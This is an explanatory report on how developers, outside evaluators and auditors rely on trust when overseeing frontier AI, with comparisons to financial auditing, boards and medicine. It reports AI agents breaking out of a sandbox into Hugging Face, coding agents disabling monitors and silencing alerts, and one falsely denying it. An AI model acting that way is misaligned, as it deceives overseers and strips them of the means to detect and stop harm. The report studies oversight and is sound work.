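OpenAI shut down the family of research models behind the breach by 23 July, and Casar notes that it also held back its largest planned training run while it validated its safeguards. OpenAI has extended chain-of-thought monitoring from coding agents to training and evaluations, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It says in hindsight that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders have not confirmed this.

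The new rule for responding to alerts may matter more, given how many warnings OpenAI had already received. When a monitor sends a severe alert, the teams on call have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, even staff who trusted the sandbox would have been expected to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false.

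Anthropic paused its hacking tests, and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked its outside testers to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to confirm that the exercise can be solved. These checks take little effort compared with the harm they might prevent, and they don't depend on how much Anthropic trusts the tester.

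The September incident suggests that OpenAI's detection improved faster than its response. California alleges that OpenAI spotted the agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before a person stepped in. If the 30-minute rule already applied to that run, OpenAI's staff did not follow it. Later that month, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Its chief executive also described an "extensive and ongoing review" of how agents use the internet during training and evaluation, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

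More monitoring also gives agents more monitors to interfere with. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*, reports two cases in which OpenAI's coding agents weakened the company's internal monitoring. The agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to do so, and one falsely denied removing a monitor. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, concludes that even the safeguards built to control AI systems are vulnerable to those systems.

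If change 101 removes a monitor, the company also loses a check on every later change, so it could do far more harm than an ordinary bug. The engineer could ask the agent whether it touched the monitoring, but she would learn more by reading the diff. A developer could also require a second person to approve any change to a monitor, which would protect the company even if she trusted the agent's answer.

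## How outside evaluators rely on trust in AI developers

Outside evaluators often can't check a developer's claims the way an engineer can check an agent's by reading its code changes, because the developer decides which models, records and staff they see. They have to take some things on trust whatever they think of the company, and how much they take on trust depends on the terms they work under.

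### What an evaluator cannot check for herself

An evaluator might sign a contract to test a new model for dangerous hacking skills before its release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually write such contracts case by case and keep them confidential. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

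Outside evaluators will probably be short of time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra and got four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. SecureBio narrowed its tests to fit, and even an evaluator with little trust in OpenAI might have done the same.

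Next the evaluator gets the model, usually through an API, which lets her send prompts and read the answers but not see inside the model. Evaluators call this black-box access. She can't tell from it whether she is testing the model that customers will get, and developers often share checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced technology, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. A launch candidate is better evidence than an early checkpoint, but she still has to trust the developer that it released the version she tested.

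A model can become riskier after testing without itself changing if the developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They also warn about models the evaluator doesn't know exist, such as an internal model with wider permissions than the public product.

An outside evaluator may also ask for logs of training runs, safety tests and incidents. If the developer sends only 1,000 of 2,000 transcripts, she can study all of them without learning that the rest exist. To find a gap, she needs a second source to compare them with. Records of computing use are one possibility, because a large block of unexplained computing time might point to a training run that the developer didn't mention.

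Interviews have a similar weakness. An employee might lie, or might describe the official policy in good faith without knowing that another team ignores it. Talking to several teams helps, since their accounts may conflict.

The developer usually reviews an outside evaluator's report before publication. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information, and then approved which of that information METR could disclose. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives the company time to fix the problems they find before publication. A delay makes sense if the finding is a security hole that criminals could use, but it also gives the developer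 some influence over when the public hears bad news.

### Four levels of taking the company's word

Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits of AI developers. In January 2026 he and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. An audit can reach a high level and still conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

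| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditor takes on trust | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells her | Any deliberate concealment, and practices that differ from the documents |
| 2 (moderate) | At least several months | That the areas she samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment |
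| 3 (high) | Several years | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Deception that compromises those tools or involves several parties |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Almost nothing the company says | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, the auditor tests several versions of a model, can switch some safety filters on and off, and interviews key staff. At level 2, she reruns a sample of the company's own tests and reads records of past decisions to check whether the company followed its own release rules. She also compares a statistical signature of the model she tested with that of the model customers use, which largely solves the problem of telling whether they are the same version.

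A level 3 auditor may examine anything, and someone other than the company must pay her. Level 4 adds surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and logs that reveal tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare level 4 to verifying an arms control treaty.

They recommended level 1 for developers of the most capable models in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought levels 3 and 4 would not be feasible before 2027 at the earliest. Even a good audit in 2026 therefore assumed that the company was not trying to deceive the auditor. They estimated, while warning of high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more.

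The proposed levels draw on practice in other industries, and the estimates of what each would catch still need testing. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that could gain work from more auditing, but these contributors also know better than most people what a developer can hide from an evaluator.

The scheme is most useful to the people who read audits. An honest level 1 conclusion might be that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A customer who concludes from this that the model can't help hackers is trusting the developer far more than the auditor did.

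### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows some of these limits in practice. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, as OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out limitations in their data.

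OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as what the agents did and whether they tried to conceal it. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, and how training had produced the behaviour. METR had said in July that a full independent investigation, including of root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

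At first the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could leave out agents that used the message board without joining the attack. OpenAI later gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using.

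METR checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good test, because if 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, a random sample of 100 would have included at least one of those messages 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board, so the test could not detect anything missing from both.

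METR said it could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board, or had falsified transcripts too subtly for anyone to notice. It also could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that the investigators used as a reader, had misled them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. As a reader, it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive.

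METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an entire level 1 audit costs about as much as those credits alone.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version, while the private version had more than 100. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This statement lets readers judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material. METR also made changes to emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft.

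### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. METR's return visits show why continuing access can help. The investigators noticed what was missing from their data only after they started using it. If they had left after two days and never returned, they would have had to rely on the narrower dataset.

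People inside a company also hear things that nobody would think to write down. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says staff "help you find your blind spots".

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and promised Faculty's evaluators access much like an employee's. NPR points out that Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic promote its tools to businesses. An evaluator whose report embarrassed Anthropic might therefore make work harder for colleagues elsewhere in Accenture.

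OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work, but considers all four organisations good choices.

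Mowshowitz quotes unusually detailed terms from Apollo for its work at OpenAI. Apollo will have six people there for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

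The terms are stricter for what staff say in conversation. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a week in October. Apollo now knows where to look, but if it can't verify this from the logs, it needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

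Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. Von Arx complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot's terms fall well short of that.

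Working closely with a developer may also affect the evaluator's judgement. After four months of sitting beside OpenAI's engineers, she may like them, believe their explanations too readily, or want OpenAI to renew the arrangement. Replacing her with a new evaluator would deal with the friendships, but her organisation would still want a renewal. Guaranteeing future access would deal with that wish but not with the friendships.

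Many of these ties exist before anyone moves in. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Excluding all of them could leave evaluators who are independent but don't know what to look for.

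Suppose an embedded evaluator finds 80% of a developer's serious problems but leaves half of those out of her public report. The public learns of 40%, the same share it would learn from an outsider who found only 40% and published them all. But the developer hears about all 80% in private and can fix them. Embedding evaluators could therefore make models safer even if their public reports became no more informative.

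### Who pays, and who opens the door

Evaluators are small compared with the companies they examine, but their funding is growing fast. METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may spread commitments over several years.

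Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators, which creates the same conflict of interest that Moore and his co-authors described in financial auditing. Anthropic says direct payment is justified for now because the work is urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had already proposed such a pool. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, much like the central pool in the Gujarat experiment.

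But money is only part of the problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Even if a fund paid METR, OpenAI could still refuse it access. Plants in Gujarat could not refuse the auditor they were assigned, and a pooled fund would need a similar rule to end this dependence. Koivula and Tlaie recognise part of this difficulty, and say that assessors also need sufficient access and a protected way to report interference.

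### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff who feel free to talk to them. On 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the previous week, publicly disputed the reasons for their dismissal. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the breach.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

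According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

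OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired each broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the company's full statement. According to the statement, OpenAI's investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and the company has never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the details. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

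The public record doesn't show which side is right. Sharing confidential material without permission could justify a dismissal even if the recipient was a respected evaluator. The researchers' former colleagues might now understandably hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. Balesni, who is not a neutral witness, said some had told him they were afraid to speak.

The researchers' letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The list of approved employees in Apollo's agreement provides a rule, and staff on the list should have less to fear from an ordinary conversation. But an employee who isn't on it can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo's team without OpenAI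 finding out, even if she wants to report something her managers would rather keep quiet.

### Whether the law gives anyone a right to inspect

A right to inspect would let someone demand access without the developer's agreement and penalise the developer for refusing. The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing this right. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

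For the Commission and its experts, the Act therefore replaces some trust with a legal right. They may still struggle to notice a missing log, but the company now has a reason not to withhold it. The Act gives METR and Apollo no such right of their own. NPR notes that it only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. The policy nonprofit Fathom developed the idea of these organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue may otherwise start approving whatever they are shown.

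A licence could make evaluators more careful, because they could lose it for approving bad work, and a registry could help customers find them. But as CNBC describes them, the California laws concern who does the checking and do not give auditors a right to enter a developer's offices or demand its logs. The FRONTIER Act, which was still a bill in Congress when CNBC reported on it in October, would also provide for independent verification organisations.

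The White House accord of September 2026 depends the most on trust. Six technology companies pledged to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, although President Trump called it "morally binding", so a company faces no legal penalty under it for choosing an undemanding evaluator or withholding its logs. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

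### Whether trust has softened an evaluation

A footnote in METR's report on the Hugging Face breach is the nearest thing to direct evidence. METR says it relies on strong working relationships with companies and was aware that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

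The footnote doesn't specify which passages changed or how, but worry about putting developers off would presumably lead to gentler wording. METR still published findings that were very damaging to OpenAI, and an evaluator that had lost its independence would probably not have told readers about the pressure.

The pressure that METR describes is also different from trust. METR wanted to keep developers willing to let investigators in, and an evaluator could want the same from a company she thought was lying to her. The remedies differ because better evidence might change the mind of an evaluator who softened her report because she believed the company, but one who softened it to protect her access would need a right to return regardless of what she wrote.

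Other signs of weak checking have similar explanations. SecureBio narrowed its tests because it had too few days, and level 1 auditors accept much of what a company says because they have no means of testing it. Conditions that could let trust soften an evaluation do exist, including shared offices, personal friendships and months of working side by side. But none of these cases shows an evaluator who could have checked a claim, chose not to because they trusted the developer, and missed something as a result.

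## Whether the findings carry over to professional oversight

METR's worry about keeping developers willing to give it access is an old one in financial auditing, where the same accountants return to a client year after year. Auditors, company directors and doctors all have a duty to judge people they know, and researchers have studied these professions for far longer than they have studied outside evaluators of AI. Whether the findings apply to AI depends on how the jobs differ.

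### What changes when checking is the job

De Jong and Elfring found that trust went with more monitoring among tax consultants, perhaps because people who get on well help each other more. Members of a work team are equals who gain from each other's work. A tax consultant who spots a colleague's mistake, for example, improves a return that her own team will send out. Trust should have less of this effect among auditors, because their checks mainly benefit the shareholders and lenders who read the accounts.

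Auditors also have a duty of professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing evidence critically. Written procedures require them, for instance, to count a sample of the stock however much they trust the manager, and a court may hold them liable if they skip it. Such rules should reduce the effect of trust on how much auditors check.

Rules have less control over an auditor's judgement than over the tests she runs. A procedure can require her to ask why a warehouse of last year's phones is still valued at full price, but she decides whether the answer is good enough. If trust weakens audits, the effect should therefore appear mainly in the explanations auditors accept, and less in the number of tests they run.

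Unlike an auditor's client, an AI agent also takes no offence, so a user can demand its logs without awkwardness, which should make checking easier. But a developer can't shame it. A finance director may keep honest books partly because exposure would end his career, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face responded to an expected check by trying to defeat it. Because the threat of exposure may not deter agents, checks on them have to work mainly by catching and stopping bad actions.

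Copies of an agent can also fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in any month. If the copies fail independently, the company should expect about one failure a month and will almost certainly see several in a year. If they all share one hidden flaw that makes them fail together, the average is still one failure a month, but there is a 94% chance of seeing none in five years (0.999⁶⁰). Shared flaws therefore make overtrust more likely, because the company is more likely to see a clean record, and that record is weaker evidence that the agents are safe.

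The same problem affects agents that review other agents. If three independent reviewers each miss a fault 20% of the time, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model could all miss it close to 20% of the time.

### Auditors who trust their clients

Auditors seem to base trust on experience. Shaub (1996), in *Trust and suspicion*, found that an auditor's trust in a client depended more on their history and the situation than on the auditor's general disposition. Kerler's dissertation, *The Effects of Auditors' Trust in Client Management on Auditors' Judgments* (2005), found that auditors trusted managers more after a satisfying audit than after an unsatisfying one.

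Kerler also asked auditors to assess a client's preferred method of recognising revenue, which determines when a sale counts towards profit. Auditors who trusted the managers more were more committed to supporting the client's method, and the more committed auditors rated it as more acceptable. The importance of the client made no difference. This is slight evidence against the view that pay matters more than trust, although the auditors in the experiment did not risk losing a real client.

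Kerler and Larry Killough published related work in 2009 on how auditors judge the risk of fraud by managers. Aschauer, Fink and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and Professional Skepticism in the Relationship between Auditors and Clients*, summarise it as showing that auditors can stay sceptical of clients they trust. Trust may therefore influence auditors more when they judge a debatable accounting choice than when they assess whether managers are committing fraud. A debatable choice leaves more room for goodwill, and auditors know they are supposed to look for fraud.

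*Attention to Evidence of Aggressive Financial Reporting and Intentional Misstatement Judgments* (Rose, 2007) reports an experiment with 125 practising auditors. Those who trusted other people less paid more attention to evidence of aggressive reporting, which stretches the rules to flatter a company's results. Auditors who paid more attention to this evidence were also more likely to believe the company had misstated its results on purpose.

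Rose measured trust in people generally, so her experiment can't show what happens as an auditor comes to trust a particular manager. But raising auditors' scepticism within the experiment also increased their attention, so a firm may be able to get its auditors to read more closely without hiring more suspicious people. UNSW BusinessThink's *Can you doubt and distrust and still do your job?* describes research in which trust and distrust are separate attitudes, and warns that distrustful people may communicate less well with their own team.

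### Whether trust and scepticism can coexist

Aschauer and colleagues argue that auditors can trust their clients and remain sceptical. They first held in-depth interviews with seven auditors and five people on the client side. One auditor said that without trust he would never accept the job. A client said, "The auditor has to be a snoop." Most interviewees saw no conflict between trust and scepticism.

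The interviews suggest two ways trust could improve an audit. Clients raised awkward problems more readily with an auditor they trusted, so the auditor knew where to look. One auditor also said he ran extra checks when he was closely involved with a client, to keep his critical distance. Quadackers (2009) had similarly proposed that senior auditors in his research combined high trust with sceptical judgement because their training had taught them to compensate for that trust.

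The researchers then surveyed 233 pairs of auditors and clients in Germany. Each auditor rated the client's benevolence and integrity, and the client rated the auditor's scepticism. After adjusting for age, firm size, length of the relationship and other factors, they found that scepticism scores were 0.24 higher for each one-unit increase in the trust score, which is about one standard deviation. They conclude that rules that keep auditors and clients from building trust will not make auditors more sceptical.

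The published figures don't fit together well, however. The researchers scored trust separately from confidence, meaning the auditor's view of the client's competence.

| Auditor's attitude to the client | Simple correlation with scepticism | Estimated effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| Confidence | 0.28 | −0.06 |

The trust and confidence scores are uncorrelated, and none of the other factors had a clear effect, so each adjusted figure should be close to its simple correlation. Both rows would make sense if somebody had swapped the labels "trust" and "confidence" in one of the two analyses. If the mistake is in the adjusted figures, the positive result belongs to confidence in the client's competence, and trust has almost no relationship with scepticism. Aschauer and colleagues note that trust has no simple correlation with scepticism but don't explain why.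 They say they found the same positive result using clients' answers about trust, but they don't give the numbers.

The measure of scepticism is also weak. Clients rated whether their auditor finds learning exciting and has self-confidence, among other things, and a client who likes his auditor may rate her highly on both. The study did not compare these ratings with errors the auditors had missed. The sample probably also favours good relationships between auditors and clients. The researchers phoned 6,500 auditors and ended up with 254 matched pairs before dropping incomplete answers, and an auditor whose client had deceived her would probably no longer have that client.

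The interviews are therefore more useful than the survey. They give plausible reasons why trust doesn't necessarily make auditors careless, but the claim that trust makes them more sceptical needs better evidence.

Aschauer and colleagues also discuss a 2007 survey by Bamber and Iyer, who asked auditors how strongly they identified with their clients. Auditors who identified more strongly were more likely to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment, while those who identified more with their profession were less likely to accept it. An auditor can believe a manager is honest and still look at the accounts from the shareholders' point of view, but if she starts to see them from the manager's, she may stop noticing what a shareholder would object to.

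### Auditors who went to university with the client's executives

Records of real audits don't rely on people's own reports of how sceptical they are. China requires audit reports to name the individual auditors who sign them, so in *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?*, Guan, Su and colleagues (2016) were able to identify auditors who had attended the same university as their client's executives.

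These connected auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, especially to clients in financial distress. The same clients were more likely to restate their earnings downwards later, which suggests that the auditors had been too lenient rather than better informed about the business by an old classmate. The clients also reported higher discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends most on managers' estimates.

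A companion study looked at ties between auditors and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, a summary of both studies, reports broadly similar results. It adds that school ties did less harm when the audit firm was large or came from another area, perhaps because a large firm has more reputation to lose.

The researchers attribute the leniency to trust, but a shared university is only a rough sign of trust. Connected auditors also earned higher fees, so money may explain part of the result. Companies also chose their own auditors, and a company with something to hide may have looked for a friendly one. CUHK Business School describes law enforcement in China as weak, which makes leniency less risky for auditors. Even so, later restatements are better evidence of harm than anything in the surveys of auditors.

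### Directors with ties to the chief executive

Outside directors advise chief executives, set their pay and decide whether they keep their jobs. In *Collaboration in the boardroom*, Westphal (1999) surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors. He found that social ties could increase the board's involvement and the company's performance, because chief executives and directors discussed problems more often.

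*It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) found a drawback to such ties in a study of 100 of the largest US companies. Directors usually count as independent if they have no financial or family ties to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim also looked for shared backgrounds, such as the same university, home region or military service, and generally counted a director as socially tied only if they found at least two. By the usual test, 87% of boards had an independent majority, but only 62% did when social ties were also counted.

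At Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the 13 directors passed the usual test, but only five passed the stricter one. One director who failed the stricter test came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university as him and had given his son a job.

Companies that passed the stricter test paid their chief executives about $3.3 million a year less, when average pay was $12.8 million. These executives' pay and job security also depended more on how well the company did.

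Westphal's results and Hwang and Kim's can both be right, because they concern different parts of a director's job. A chief executive may ask a friend on the board for advice about a struggling product when he would hide the problem from a stranger. But the same friend may be slow to cut his pay if the product fails.

Social ties between directors and a chief executive may be a sign of the executive's power as well as a cause of weak oversight. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, found that companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to appoint directors with existing ties to the chief executive. A powerful chief executive might have secured high pay even from a board with no such ties.

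Independence rules can also shift ties elsewhere. In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, Kim and Lu (2016) found that chief executives' ties to other top executives increased after new rules made US boards more independent. These ties came from appointing the executives or already knowing them. The increase did not occur at companies where ties between the chief executive and the independent directors had grown. A developer that had to accept an unfamiliar evaluator might similarly assign a loyal manager to decide which records the evaluator sees.

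The effect of personal ties on oversight depends on whom the overseer knows. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) presents the argument that directors who know other executives can get unfiltered information and use it to verify what the chief executive tells them. The opposing argument is that the chief executive uses those ties to strengthen his own position. Similarly, an AI evaluator who is friends with an engineer may get useful information, while one who is friends with the head of the company is more likely to soften her report.

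### Doctors who don't report a colleague

Doctors are closer to the engineers at a developer, because they work alongside the people they are supposed to report. *Physicians' perceptions, preparedness for reporting, and experiences* (DesRoches and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,891 US doctors. Only 64% fully accepted a duty to report colleagues who were significantly impaired, for example by alcohol, or otherwise incompetent to practise. About 17% had direct knowledge of such a colleague, and a third of those doctors had not reported that colleague.

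Edward Langston, a trustee of the American Medical Association, pointed out in American Medical News (2010) that only about 5% of all the doctors surveyed had failed to make a report they should have made. That figure is correct (17% knew of someone to report and 33% of those did not report, which gives about 5.6%), but it counts doctors who knew of nobody to report as having behaved well. The 33% figure better measures what doctors do when they have a reason to act.

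According to NEJM Clinician, the most common reason doctors gave for staying silent was that they thought someone else was dealing with the problem. Other common reasons were a belief that nothing would happen and fear of retribution. The third who stay silent may therefore matter even when several people know about each case. If three doctors know that a surgeon drinks before operations, and each independently has a 67% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is under 4%. But if each doctor thinks another is dealing with it, their choices are not independent, and all three may be waiting for each other, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

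Fierce Healthcare reports that 76% of doctors in hospitals and 77% of those in universities or medical schools had reported the colleague they knew about, compared with 44% of those elsewhere, including small practices. Doctors in a small practice probably know each other better, but they may also depend on each other's income and have no reporting procedure to follow. The survey did not measure trust or friendship, so it can't separate these possible causes.

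Newer surveys suggest that doctors and nurses still accept reporting in principle more readily than they accept its consequences. Of the 211 cancer-care staff surveyed in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, 65% felt a need to reveal errors, but 53% felt that doing so could humiliate a colleague. In a survey included in a recent review, *Health professions education and unprofessional behaviour in the global south*, 73% of respondents thought doctors should report unprofessional colleagues, but only 36% supported dismissal for serious misconduct.

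### Replacing the person who checks

If long relationships make auditors lenient, regulators could end the relationships. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the partner who leads an audit to hand it over after at most five years (Lennox 2014, *Auditor tenure and rotation*), but the audit firm can stay.

Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, tested a similar rule in China. They had unusual data on audit adjustments, which are corrections an auditor requires a company to make before it publishes its accounts. Their sample covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School.

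Adjustments were more frequent in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year, when she had known the client longest. If familiarity were the only influence, her last year should have been among her most lenient. The researchers think she cleaned up the accounts because a colleague was about to take them over. That supports the view that incentives can matter more than trust, since there was no obvious reason for her opinion of the client to change that year.

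ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports no sign that companies reversed the final-year adjustments the following year, which suggests that new partners did not find more to correct only because they disagreed with their predecessors.

Other studies are less favourable. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found worse financial reporting in a new partner's first two years than in the old partner's last two, especially at larger clients. A new partner doesn't yet know the client's business. The comparison may exaggerate the damage, because any successor will look worse if departing partners make a special effort before they leave.

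Firth, Rui and Wu (2012), in *How Do Various Forms of Auditor Rotation Affect Audit Quality?*, found that after mandatory partner rotation in China, auditors were more likely to qualify their opinion of the accounts, but only in less developed regions. Rotation may add little where courts and regulators already keep auditors careful.

Companies can also find ways around the rotation rule. China lets a partner return to a client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that a client's previous partner was more likely to return if the client had faced larger audit adjustments shortly before the two years were up. Some of those clients may have wanted a less demanding auditor back.

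Replacing the whole audit firm is a stronger remedy but costs more, because the new firm has to learn everything from scratch. When the US General Accounting Office studied mandatory firm rotation in 2003, nearly all the largest audit firms estimated that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than later ones. They had reason to emphasise the cost, because they stood to lose clients. The office concluded that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits. The European Union later required it for listed companies and banks, generally after ten years. Firth and colleagues found that mandatory firm rotation had no effect on auditors' opinions in China, so there is little evidence that the extra cost is justified.

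### Planting faults to keep inspectors alert

Rotating inspectors doesn't help when they stop noticing faults because they almost never see one. This can happen even when trust plays no part. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

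Airports deal with the problem partly by planting fake threats. Their software adds a picture of a gun or a knife to the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. The screener sees more threats and gets feedback, and her employer gets a record of how many she catches.

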